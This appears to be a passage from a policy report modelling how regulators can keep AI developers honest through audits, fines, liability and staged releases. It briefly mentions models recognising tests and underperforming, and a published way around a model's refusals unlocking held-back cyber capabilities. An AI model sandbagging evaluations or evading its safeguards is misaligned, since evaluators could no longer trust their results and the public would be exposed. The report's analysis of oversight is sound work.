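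Article 92 is the only provision in the table that gives the developer no say in who the verifier is. The Commission can use it to judge compliance when the information a developer has supplied is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission is not required to use Article 92, so the provision's value depends on how often the Commission does so and whether it has staff who can use the access it obtains.

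A modest change to the FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary assign the verifier from the licensed list and collect the fee through a levy. For the five or so very large developers, ARI's arrangement, in which the developer chooses one verifier and is assigned another, would cost more but let officials compare the two verifiers.

### Signs of a captured or overloaded verifier

A regulator can detect some bad verification without repeating the work. In Gujarat, the most visible warning sign was the low price of audits, since nobody can honestly sell an audit for much less than it costs to carry out. An AI regulator could ask how many specialist hours and how much computing power went into each report, then compare them with the fee.

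Another sign is a cluster of results just inside a legal threshold. The back-checks of plants showed no such cluster, which counts against the innocent explanation that plants were aiming to comply narrowly. For an AI developer with only a few models, the equivalent would be cyber scores that repeatedly fall just below the threshold even as the models improve on everything else. The regulator should also worry if a developer's chosen verifier regularly finds fewer problems than the assigned one, if one developer supplies most of a verifier's income, or if evaluators often leave to work for companies they have assessed.

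The OpenAI investigation shows how an evaluator can be overloaded. It covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and took six days on site instead of the planned two. The evaluators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that analysis alone cost about $400,000 in computing charges. METR disclosed these limits, so readers could allow for them. A regulator should be more suspicious of a report on a large company that lists no unanswered questions, relies on the developer's summaries, or describes a system that engineers have since replaced.

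The direction of a verifier's mistakes can help show whether it is captured or overloaded. A captured verifier mainly misses things that would cost its client money, while an overloaded one also makes mistakes that don't help the client. Gujarat's auditors seem to have made both kinds of mistakes. They hid violations, but they also reported some very clean plants as only just within the limit, probably because inventing a plausible figure was cheaper than measuring. More money and time would help an overloaded verifier, but a captured one needs to be paid by someone other than its client.

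## Setting audit rates and penalties so that honest reporting pays

Careful verification is expensive, and most of the claims a verifier checks will be true. A regulator can avoid much of the expense by checking a random sample of claims, if it punishes false ones heavily enough. A developer then has to weigh what it would save by lying against the risk of an audit.

### The condition for honesty

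In the running example, a developer with a dangerous model saves 8 units if the regulator believes that the model is harmless. Suppose the regulator audits a share *a* of such claims, and an audit of a dangerous model exposes the danger with probability *d*. A developer whose lie comes out pays a fine *F* and also gets the full oversight it was trying to avoid, which costs it another 8 units. Honesty therefore pays when

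*a* × *d* × (*F* + 8) ≥ 8.

With a fine of 50 and a detection rate of 0.6, the regulator has to audit at least 8/(0.6 × 58), or about 23 per cent, of "not dangerous" claims.

If every developer is then honest, the 20 per cent with dangerous models admit it and get full oversight, which is worth 0.2 × 70 = 14 units per model. The other 80 per cent report that their models are harmless. Auditing 23 per cent of them at 3 units each costs 0.8 × 0.23 × 3 = 0.55 units per model, so the policy is worth about 13.45. A regulator who could see which models are dangerous would get 14, which is only slightly more.

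The regulator could instead run the same test on every model and give light oversight to those that pass. That would be worth 8.4 units per model before the cost of testing and 5.4 after it, which is less than the 7.6 from full oversight for everyone. The test would miss 40 per cent of the dangerous models, and each miss loses 70 units. When the test is used to deter lying, it doesn't have to identify the dangerous models, because their developers already know which ones they are. It only has to make developers expect to do worse by lying than by reporting honestly, and the regulator runs it on fewer than one model in five.

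Producing a false report may cost a developer money. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) includes this cost in its model of an AI agent that submits its reasoning for audit. (The condition printed in the paper adds the cost to the gain from lying, but the paper's payoffs imply subtracting it.) If falsified logs cost a developer 2 units more than honest ones, the developer would save only 6 by lying, and the regulator could cut the audit rate to about 17 per cent. This is another reason to require detailed records, since they cost more to falsify.

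Employees can also expose a lie. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone at the company reports it, the regulator needs to audit only about 7 per cent of claims to keep developers honest. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to remind every year the staff who handle critical safety risks of their rights, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). But amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A developer that gave its most sensitive testing to contractors would therefore run less risk of exposure.

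Besides lying or admitting the danger, a developer can make the model less dangerous. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a further 2 if the fake is exposed. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40 per cent chance, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. Similarly, if a developer could remove a dangerous capability at a cost of 6 units, audits that made lying unprofitable would lead it to do so rather than accept oversight costing 8 units.

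### Which claims to audit

The regulator doesn't need to audit developers that admit a danger, because they gain nothing by inventing one unless they want to impress investors. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) worked out the general principle. In one version of its model, an investor finances a firm, and only the firm can see its profit unless the firm pays to have the figure verified. Under the best fixed rule, which resembles a bond, the firm pays an agreed sum, and its accounts are checked only if it says it can't pay. The agreed sum can't depend on the unverified profit, because the firm would always report whichever profit let it pay least.

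For AI, full oversight is the equivalent of the agreed sum, and a developer that asks for lighter oversight may be audited. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, reach a similar result for a firm that reports its costs before the regulator sets its prices. The regulator audits when the firm reports high costs, and orders a refund to consumers if the true costs prove lower than the report implied.

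Townsend also showed that random checks can be better for both sides than a fixed rule. In the running example, auditing every "not dangerous" claim would cost 2.4 units per model instead of 0.55 and reduce the value of the policy to 11.6. But Townsend assumed that verification never makes mistakes. With a perfect test, the regulator in the example would need to audit only 14 per cent of claims.

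### The danger of auditing slightly too little

If the regulator audits 20 per cent of claims instead of 23, a developer with a dangerous model gains about 1 unit by lying. Every such developer therefore lies, and the policy is worth about 1.1 units per model, far less than the default. Auditing 30 per cent instead of 23 lowers the policy's value by less than 0.2 units. A regulator who is unsure of the numbers should therefore audit more than the formula requires.

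Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, find the same sudden change in a model of an agency that pays benefits. In their example, half of the applicants are entitled to 1 unit and half to 2, and a false claim to the higher payment brings a penalty of 4. If the agency audits less than a quarter of the claims for 2 units, everyone claims 2 units. If it audits more than a quarter, everyone tells the truth, and the agency's return rises from about 0.25 to nearly 1.9. At exactly a quarter, applicants are indifferent between the two.

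A fixed budget makes the problem worse, because each lie adds to the number of developers claiming to be harmless and reduces the chance that the regulator will audit any one of them. Suppose there are twenty developers, four of them with dangerous models, and the regulator can afford four audits. If three of the four tell the truth, the fourth would be one of 17 claiming to be harmless. Its chance of being audited would be 23.5 per cent, just enough to keep it honest. But if one of the other three lies, the chance falls to four in 18, or 22 per cent, and lying becomes the better choice. The four may then all end up lying. A fifth audit would prevent this, because the regulator would check a quarter of the developers even if all twenty claimed to be harmless. Das and colleagues prove more generally that, below a certain budget, everyone making the most favourable claim is always a possible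 outcome, however the regulator allocates its audits.

Successful deterrence can also weaken political support for audits. If every developer is honest, the audits never catch anyone, and a finance ministry may ask why it is paying for them. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) derives a minimum audit probability like the one above, but for audits that always detect a false report. Its result holds only if the regulator can credibly commit to the audit rate in advance and can collect the fines. A legislature could make that commitment more credible by writing a minimum rate into law and having the regulator choose which claims to audit by public lottery.

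A run of clean audits might also mean that the auditors are missing problems. The regulator can check for this by occasionally giving the auditors a model it knows to be dangerous, without telling them.

### Where deterrence fails

**Weak tests.** If audits detect only 15 per cent of dangerous models, the regulator has to audit 92 per cent of claims. The policy is still worth about 11.8 units, even though the same test would be useless as a screen. But if the true detection rate were 13 per cent, perhaps because some models recognise the test and underperform, developers would gain by lying even if the regulator audited every claim. Nobody can measure detection rates that precisely, so a regulator with such a weak test should keep the default.

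If the fine is too small, no audit rate is high enough to deter lying. With a fine of 5 and a detection rate of 0.6, a developer that lies to save 8 units risks losing 13, the fine plus the saving. Even if the regulator audits every claim, the developer's expected loss is only 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 units, which is less than the 8 it saves. A regulator may also misjudge the saving. It can avoid this by setting the fine as a multiple of whatever the developer gained, which an investigator can estimate from the company's accounts after exposing the lie. That is easier than predicting the gain in advance. With a fine of five times the saving and the same detection rate, auditing 28 per cent of claims is enough whether the lie saved 8 units or 800. Das and colleagues mention that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover.

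A developer that hasn't tested its model can't be sure that calling it harmless is a lie. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, it expects to lose only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units by making the claim, and it saves 8. If every developer were in this position, they would all make the claim, and the policy would be worth about 1.2 units per model. A larger fine could deter them, but at an audit rate of 23 per cent it would have to be above 280 units.

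It is better to accept the claim only from developers that have done a specified set of tests, and to punish those that haven't. If a full set of tests costs 5 units and always finds any danger that exists, the policy is worth about 8.45 units, slightly more than the default. The deterrent therefore has the largest advantage when developers already know what their models can do, and a much smaller one when the cost of finding out has to be counted too.

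If the audit also wrongly flags one harmless model in ten, an honest developer has a 2.3 per cent chance of being wrongly fined 58 units, an expected loss of 1.33. It will still claim that its model is harmless, because the claim saves it 8 units. But if the regulator audited every claim and kept the same fine, the expected loss would be 5.8 units, and many honest developers might decide that the claim wasn't worth the risk.

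Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that when audits make such mistakes, the best amount of auditing for society is the least that deters cheating. They also find that an institution that isn't harmed by false accusations will prefer severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts the harm to honest people will prefer milder penalties with more detection. A regulator short of inspectors may also prefer severe penalties, since raising the fine from 50 to 108 would let it halve its audits. But a mistaken fine of 108 could bankrupt a small company, so the regulator should sometimes keep the lower fine and audit more.

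The regulator can also require a second test to confirm a bad result before it fines anyone. If the two tests are independent and have the same error rates, the chance of a false alarm falls from 10 per cent to 1. The chance of detecting a real danger also falls, from 60 per cent to 36, so the regulator has to audit about 38 per cent of claims. The honest developer's expected loss falls from 1.33 units to 0.22, and the policy is still worth about 13 units.

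Vague laws can have the same effect as false alarms. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer says some companies he works with dropped hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms were better than human judgment alone at choosing people on merit. He blames laws such as one in Illinois, which prohibits discriminatory outcomes from AI in hiring but defines AI very broadly. This is his own account of his clients, but one would expect companies to act this way when they can't tell in advance whether they will be punished.

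### A discount for owning up

A developer may discover in March that the claim it made in January was false. If the regulator audits 30 per cent of claims, a developer that stays silent expects to lose 0.3 × 0.6 × 58 = 10.4 units. If it confesses, it pays 8 units for oversight plus any fine the law sets for confessing. It will therefore confess only if that fine is below about 2.4 units. If the law fines it 50 units whether or not it confesses, it can expect to lose less by staying silent.

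In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) identify two advantages of schemes that encourage confession. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to find the people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. That certainty would help a small developer that could survive a fine of 2 units but not one of 50.

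The discount for confessing needs limits. If confessing carried no fine, a developer could lie, have some months of light duties and then confess. If the delay saved it 1 unit, the reduced fine should be at least 1. The discount should also end before the regulator announces which claims it will audit. Otherwise, every developer with a dangerous model could lie and confess only if its claim were chosen. At an audit rate of 30 per cent, it would have to confess three times in ten. Its expected cost would be about 3 units, and it would save 8.

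### Letting developers choose their rules

A regulator can sometimes get companies to reveal what they know by offering them a choice. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) models a regulator that doesn't know a monopoly's costs. The regulator bases the price and subsidy on the cost the firm reports, and sets them so that the firm has no incentive to misreport. This amounts to offering the firm a menu of prices and subsidies. The menu works because firms with different costs value the options differently. For example, a low price with high sales is worth more to a firm with lower costs.

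Every developer in the running example saves the same 8 units from light duties, so they would all choose the lightest duties on any menu. The regulator has to add something, such as an audit or liability for harm, that makes the light option more expensive for developers of dangerous models.

Fryer proposes menus of this kind for AI. In a two-track version, a company on track A gets lighter duties but gives a certified auditor full access. A company on track B doesn't have to open its records, but it is strictly liable, meaning it pays for any harm it causes even if it was careful.

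Suppose opening its records costs a company 1 unit, the auditor catches 60 per cent of dangerous models, and the fine is 50 units. Suppose also that a company on track B can avert the harm by spending 10 units on precautions.

| | Track A: audit | Track B: liability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless model | 1 | 2 in expected damages |
| Dangerous model | 1 + 0.6 × 58 = 35.8 | 80 in expected damages, or 10 for precautions |

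The developers sort themselves as intended. Those with harmless models choose track A, and those with dangerous ones choose track B and take precautions.

The menu fails in two cases. A developer that thinks its model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous expects to pay about 8 units on track A and 10 on track B, so it chooses track A, where the auditor misses 40 per cent of dangerous models. A developer that can pay at most 5 units in damages chooses track B, takes no precautions and leaves the public to bear the other 75 units.

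Another obstacle is that Baron and Myerson's regulator can pay subsidies, whereas an AI regulator would struggle to justify paying companies to be truthful. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study the same problem without payments and give conditions under which a price cap is the best policy. A price cap applies one rule to every firm, much like a default scope of oversight. AI regulators have more tools than a price cap because they can vary duties and fines. Singh and colleagues note that their menu of licences tied to test results could be turned into a contract that penalises companies according to the evidence.

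### What developers stand to lose today

Legal ceilings on fines are much higher in the European Union than in California or New York. Under the AI Act, the ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. This ceiling covers companies that intentionally or negligently give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. (Fryer's figure of 7 per cent is the Act's ceiling for other offences.) California's ceiling is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced ceilings of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

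The table compares these ceilings with the revenue of three hypothetical developers, counting one euro as one dollar for simplicity. The smallest developer's revenue is at the threshold where California and New York begin to treat a frontier developer as large.

| Yearly revenue | EU ceiling | California, per violation | New York, later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $15 million (3%) | 0.2% of revenue | 0.6% of revenue |
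| $5 billion | $150 million (3%) | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion (3%) | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The honesty condition gives the largest saving from a false claim that each fine could deter. Suppose the regulator audits 23 per cent of claims, an audit catches 60 per cent of false ones, and a developer that is caught pays the fine and loses whatever it had saved. A fine of $1 million then deters only lies that save less than about $160,000. If the regulator audited every claim, the same fine would deter lies that save less than $1.5 million. For the developer with $5 billion in revenue, the European ceiling deters lies that save up to about $24 million at the 23 per cent audit rate and $225 million if the Commission audits every claim.

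A company of that size takes in almost $14 million a day. Avoiding a week's delay to a product that brings in a tenth of its sales would protect nearly $10 million of revenue. The European fine could exceed that, but the American ones could not.

This comparison is slightly unfair to California, because SB 53 doesn't offer lighter duties to developers that deny a danger. Its fines only have to deter lies that developers tell for other reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity or a delayed launch. One deception could also involve several violations. Morrison Foerster lists separate penalties for publishing a deficient document, making an unlawful statement, failing to report an incident and breaking the company's own safety framework. But even four maximum fines would total less than half a day's revenue for the $5 billion company.

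With a low ceiling, serious lies also draw much the same penalty as minor ones. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) discusses *marginal deterrence*, the principle that penalties should keep rising with the severity of the offence so that offenders have a reason to commit the lesser one. SB 53 ties the penalty to severity but caps it at $1 million. A company already facing the maximum for hiding a moderate weakness would pay no more for hiding a catastrophic one in the same statement.

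An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have avoided some of these problems. Its fines could reach 10 per cent of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the fines could be up to $100 million and then $300 million. The European rule has the further advantage of covering negligence, so the Commission can fine a company that gave a wrong answer because it didn't try to find the right one. California's good-faith exemption makes such a company harder to punish.

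### Liability as a substitute

Lawmakers could rely on lawsuits instead of audits. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm from a dangerous model would face 80 units in damages under light oversight, compared with 8 for full oversight, so it would have no reason to lie.

Liability also deters developers that don't know whether their models are dangerous, which audits fail to do. A developer that sees a 20 per cent chance of danger would expect to pay 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 2 = 17.6 units in damages under light oversight, so it would either accept full oversight or test the model to find out. Liability also covers dangers that no official thought to test for.

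But it depends on whether the developer can pay. An expected harm of 80 units could be an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 or a 1 per cent chance of losing 8,000. A developer with assets of 500 can pay for the smaller accident in full, but in the larger one it would lose only its 500. Its expected loss from the larger accident is therefore 5 units, less than the 8 that oversight costs. If it also thinks victims would have only an even chance of proving their case, its expected loss falls to 2.5.

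Frontier laws target harms that a developer may be unable to pay for. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Damage at that threshold would equal two years' revenue for a company that barely qualified as a large developer, and a successful lawsuit would not reverse any deaths.

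Partial liability is still useful alongside audits. If a developer with a dangerous model expects to pay 5 units in damages when its lie goes undetected, the regulator can keep it honest by auditing about 9 per cent of claims instead of 23 per cent. If lawmakers limited developers' liability in exchange for audits, they would have to fund more audits.

Limited assets also weaken fines. A developer that owns only 20 units can't pay a larger fine, so the regulator would have to audit two-thirds of its claims. Since a regulator can usually find out roughly how much a company owns, it could audit poorer developers more often. It could also require a deposit of 50 units, or insurance that pays the fine, before accepting a claim that a model is harmless. Honest small developers that couldn't raise the deposit would then stay under full oversight, at a cost of 8 units each.

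## Permitting release in stages when capability stays uncertain

Audits help little when a developer itself does not know whether its model is dangerous. If the available tests are also weak, nobody can settle the question before release. The regulator can keep such a model under full oversight indefinitely, or it can let a small number of people use the model and observe the results. Under *staged permission*, the regulator approves limited use, then widens or withdraws that approval based on the evidence gathered.

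### Why making developers pay for harm is not enough

Liability gives a developer reason to take only as much care as its expected damages justify. In the running example, a developer that puts the probability that its model is dangerous at *q* expects to pay 80*q* + 2(1 − *q*) units in damages under light oversight. Full oversight would cost it 8 units. It will therefore prefer light oversight if *q* is below about 7.7 per cent, even if the regulator is right that the probability is 20 per cent.

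*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses this kind of disagreement. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to some or all of the population in the first period and decide again in the second. Each additional user adds to the harm everyone suffers. The developer bears little of that harm and is at least as optimistic about it as the regulator. A limited first release may produce public evidence, which both sides then use to revise their estimates.

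If the regulator and developer agree about the risk, a tax equal to the actual damage leads the developer to make the best choices for society. But an optimistic developer underestimates what it will pay, so it releases too widely. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm, but the right amount depends on what the developer believes. An optimist expects more future profit from a trial and will want a larger one, so its tax has to be higher. The regulator can't observe these beliefs, and if it asks, the developer will pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower tax. A single tax rate for all developers suits the average one and leaves others with trials too large or too small.

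A limit on the number of users avoids the problem. The regulator works out the best size for a trial from its own estimates, and every developer releases to as many people as the limit allows. After the trial, the regulator either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. It never has to find out what the developer believes. (A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would have the same effect, so the important feature is the hard limit.)

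The best trial size depends on how fast a trial produces information. Suppose a trial's chance of revealing how harmful a system is rises in proportion to the square root of the number of users, and reaches 100 per cent with a release to 10 per cent of the population. A release to 2.5 per cent then has a 50 per cent chance. Suppose also that the expected future gain from learning, per member of the population, is a tenth of the expected net harm from each extra trial user. Under the model's formula, the best trial then covers 2.5 per cent of the population. A developer that thought the gain was a fifth of the harm would want 10 per cent.

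These results assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, that the regulator can reverse a release, and that both sides see the trial's results. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer's optimism is justified, the limit will hold back a good product.

They also think liability works well where developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little, and they assume that the disagreement is honest. A developer hiding a danger could undermine a trial by choosing customers who are unlikely to expose it. The regulator should therefore have a say in who takes part and get the logs directly.

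### The trial in numbers

In the running example, suppose a trial exposes the public to 5 per cent of the harm from a dangerous model, or 4 units, and the delay loses 2 units of value. Since one model in five is dangerous and the harm from trying out a harmless model is small enough to ignore, the expected harm from the trial is 0.8 units. If the trial always shows correctly whether a model is dangerous, the regulator can apply full oversight to dangerous models only. The policy is then worth 14 − 0.8 − 2 = 11.2 units per model, compared with 7.6 for full oversight of every model.

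If the trial reveals nothing, the regulator falls back on full oversight and has spent 2.8 units for no benefit. The policy is worth 4.8 + 6.4*r* units if the trial has probability *r* of revealing the truth.

| Chance that the trial reveals the truth | Value per model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8 |
| 44% | 7.6, the same as full oversight for every model |
| 70% | 9.3 |
| 100% | 11.2 |

This calculation assumes that the regulator can tell an uninformative trial from a reassuring one. Often it can't, because nothing bad happens in either. If the regulator treats every such trial as proof that the model is harmless, the policy is worth only 14*r* − 2.8 units, and it beats the default only if the trial exposes more than about 74 per cent of dangerous models.

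A trial in which nothing goes wrong may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that one user in 10,000 could do serious damage with it. Even if it is, a trial with 200 typical users has a 98 per cent chance of including no such person, so a trial without incident should lower the regulator's estimate only to 19.7 per cent. The regulator would learn more by asking skilled testers to attempt the damage under controlled conditions.

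Longer trials can reveal more but also cost more. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. (He notes that he isn't speaking for OpenAI.) In the example, a trial that always reveals the truth is worthwhile if the delay costs less than 5.6 units. If each month of delay costs 2 units, the trial can last a little under three months.

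### When the first stage comes too late

The trial works in the example because it exposes only a small share of the harm. If a trial exposes more than 27.5 per cent of the harm, it is worse than applying full oversight to every model, even if it always reveals whether a model is dangerous. If a small release can cause the whole harm, the regulator learns that the model is dangerous only after the damage is done. It then prevents no harm and loses 2 units to the delay, so light oversight would have been better.

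The number of users can therefore be a poor guide to the risk. A hundred thousand people asking for help with essays may pose less risk than one person trying to make a pathogen. A release also stops being limited if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. In the special case of an irreversible release, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator can only allow or forbid it.

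Internal deployment may also expose the public to harm before the trial starts. Suppose a developer uses its model for six months to write software and run experiments, and this exposes the public to 30 per cent of the harm from a dangerous model. A perfect trial after those six months is worth 11.2 − 0.3 × 16 = 6.4 units, whereas ordinary full oversight from the first day of internal use would have been worth 7.6. Regulators should therefore treat internal use as the first stage of permission and limit what the model can reach and how long it can run unattended, though many lack the legal authority to do this.

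### A limit that moves with the regulator's evidence

While Guerreiro and colleagues mostly consider releases that a regulator can undo, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a technology whose every step, in research or deployment, is permanent. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and taking it further increases the benefit or harm. The developer is more willing to take risks than the regulator and learns at least as much along the way. The regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly how much risk it will accept, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

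That rule is an *adaptive sandbox*. The developer can proceed freely up to the point where the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself using only its own evidence. This limit moves outward when that evidence is reassuring and inward when it isn't, although moving it inward can't undo steps the developer has already taken.

The developer is free below the limit because its decision to stop is informative. If a company that worries less than the regulator decides that going further is too risky, a regulator with the company's information would agree. A subsidy for continuing would weaken this signal. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention the legal scholar Hilary Allen's criticism that financial regulators became cheerleaders for the firms in their sandboxes, and they interpret this cheerleading as such a subsidy. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by giving developers more protection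 from lawsuits each time they widened a release. A fixed duty to report would do less damage because the burden doesn't depend on how far the developer goes.

The developer's decision to continue is harder to interpret, because the developer may have excellent evidence that the technology is safe or just enough to satisfy itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second case *weak optimism*.

For example, suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 50 per cent chance of causing a visible disaster at each stage of its release. If no disaster occurs, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 11 per cent after the first stage, 6 per cent after the second and 3 per cent after the third. But each stage has ten times as many users as the one before, so the developer and the regulator both require a lower probability each time before continuing.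 The developer requires it to be below 12, 7 and 4 per cent after the three stages, while the regulator would require it to be below 5, 2 and 1 per cent. The developer therefore continues after every stage, although a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped the release after the first.

If the first stage had revealed nothing, the probability would have stayed at 20 per cent and the developer would have stopped there. A little reassuring evidence can therefore lead to a worse outcome than none. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this is most likely for technologies with rare but extreme harms, where everyone gradually becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster.

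They show that without a hard limit, even small differences in attitude to risk can greatly change the worst-case loss. In one example, the regulator has a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 (higher numbers mean a stronger dislike of risk). If the developer's coefficient is 1.6, the worst-case loss is bad but bounded. If it is 1.4, the worst-case loss grows without limit as the technology becomes more powerful. A tax can stop the developer at the right point given the developer's current beliefs, but the tax may stop working as the developer grows more confident.

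Unlike random audits, the adaptive sandbox needs no commitment from the regulator, because the regulator never has a reason to break its own rule. If the developer stops early, the regulator infers that it would have wanted to stop too, so it doesn't offer looser terms to restart the project, and the developer gains nothing by stalling. A developer that reaches the limit and wants to go further may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator has good reason to keep the limit. This assumes that the regulator cares only about the public's benefits and risks. A minister may have other reasons to move the limit, such as wanting a new data centre in a marginal constituency.

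A limit set for the worst case also stops a developer that has excellent private evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that robustness often isn't a good guide to policy, but they defend it for risky technologies. They argue that the drawback is small if the regulator learns quickly, since the limit will soon move. If the regulator learns slowly, softer rules leave the public exposed to developers whose optimism rests on weak evidence.

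The limit therefore depends on what the regulator learns for itself. If officials get no new evidence, the limit should stay where it is, however confident the developer becomes. Drug trials work similarly. Each phase involves more patients, the company can stop at any time, and the regulator decides between phases whether the evidence justifies the next one. Staging AI releases is harder because nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model is safe.

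### Relaxing a duty of human approval

Regulators can use the same method for a rule that requires a person to approve a system's actions. In this case, the limit is the set of actions the system can take without approval.

Suppose an AI system at a bank proposes transfers and a clerk approves each one. A check costs $2, a wrong transfer loses $5,000, and the clerk catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Checking saves an average of $3,000 per wrong proposal, so it is worth the cost if more than one proposal in 1,500 is wrong. If 4,500 proposals in a row contained no errors, the bank could be 95 per cent confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true error rate is below one in 1,500.

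The clerk's records aren't enough to establish this, because the clerk misses 40 per cent of the errors. Someone else would have to check those 4,500 proposals thoroughly. The regulator also needs to know how reliably the clerk catches errors, which an inspector can measure by planting wrong transfers among the real ones and counting how many the clerk misses.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of this kind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its limits, remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the clerk attended a training course and has a stop button. To find out whether the clerk notices errors, the auditor has to watch the clerk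 work through realistic cases. Langer and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive and that their results may not apply in other settings. They suggest using a checklist first and adding a study where the checklist gives no clear answer.

A checklist alone is weak evidence for relaxing the duty, because it doesn't measure the system's error rate or the clerk's. A poor result for the clerk shouldn't count in favour of relaxing it either. If the clerk caught only 5 per cent of wrong transfers, checking would be worth its cost only when more than one proposal in 125 was wrong. If the regulator granted exemptions on that basis, a bank could get one by giving its clerks too little time to check transfers. The regulator should first require the bank to improve the checks.

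It can also relax the duty in steps, starting with small transfers. If a wrong transfer loses only $500, checking costs more than it saves once fewer than one proposal in 150 is wrong, and about 450 correct proposals are enough to show this. The bank could later raise the limit, with a cap on the daily total so that one fault can't empty an account. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a record, should be the last to lose their approval step.

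The bank should keep checking a random sample. Suppose it checks 50 transfers a day and the error rate suddenly rises to one in 100. A clerk who catches 60 per cent of errors would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one error within four days.

Full approval should return automatically if the sample reveals more errors than the permitted rate, if the developer changes the model, or if the bank gives it new tools. It should also return if somebody finds a way to trick the system, because a long record of honest transfers shows little about how the system responds to a fraudster. A change of clerk or a much heavier workload calls for a new test of the clerk. After any of these events, the bank can regain its exemption by producing new evidence.

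### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the preview version had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened access in June from roughly 50 organisations to 200. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as a real example of the limited trial in their model. When they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

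Glasswing also shows the limits of voluntary trials. The company decided when to widen access, whereas in the theoretical model the regulator decides. Organisations chosen for their trustworthiness can show how good the AI model is at finding flaws, and they have time to fix some before criminals get similar tools. But they have little reason to try to get around the AI model's safeguards, so the trial reveals less about how well those would work after public release.

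This is close to Ball's objection to narrow releases. He argues that companies can improve safeguards only with data from large numbers of real users, and that restricting powerful models to a few organisations concentrates power in already powerful groups. His first point is strong where failures are frequent and minor, since the company can learn from them and fix them, but much weaker where a single failure could be catastrophic. There, paid attackers working in a closed environment are a safer source of the same data.

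With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restricted only the advanced cyber functions, so most customers could use the model for other work during the trial. The wider release can show how well the model refuses cyber requests, and the small group of testers can show what the full capabilities can do. But if someone published a reliable way around the refusals, customers in the wider release could also use the capabilities that OpenAI had held back.

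### Government access under Executive Order 14409

The American government's version of staged release began with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. A draft of the order had set the period at 90 days.

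The scheme therefore has three groups of users: the government, the trusted partners and the public. Unlike the staged permission in the two economic models, it has no published rule for moving from one group to the next. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues for the order. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but it sets up a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any workable compulsory scheme would need. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, officials could finally use their own evidence to move the limit.

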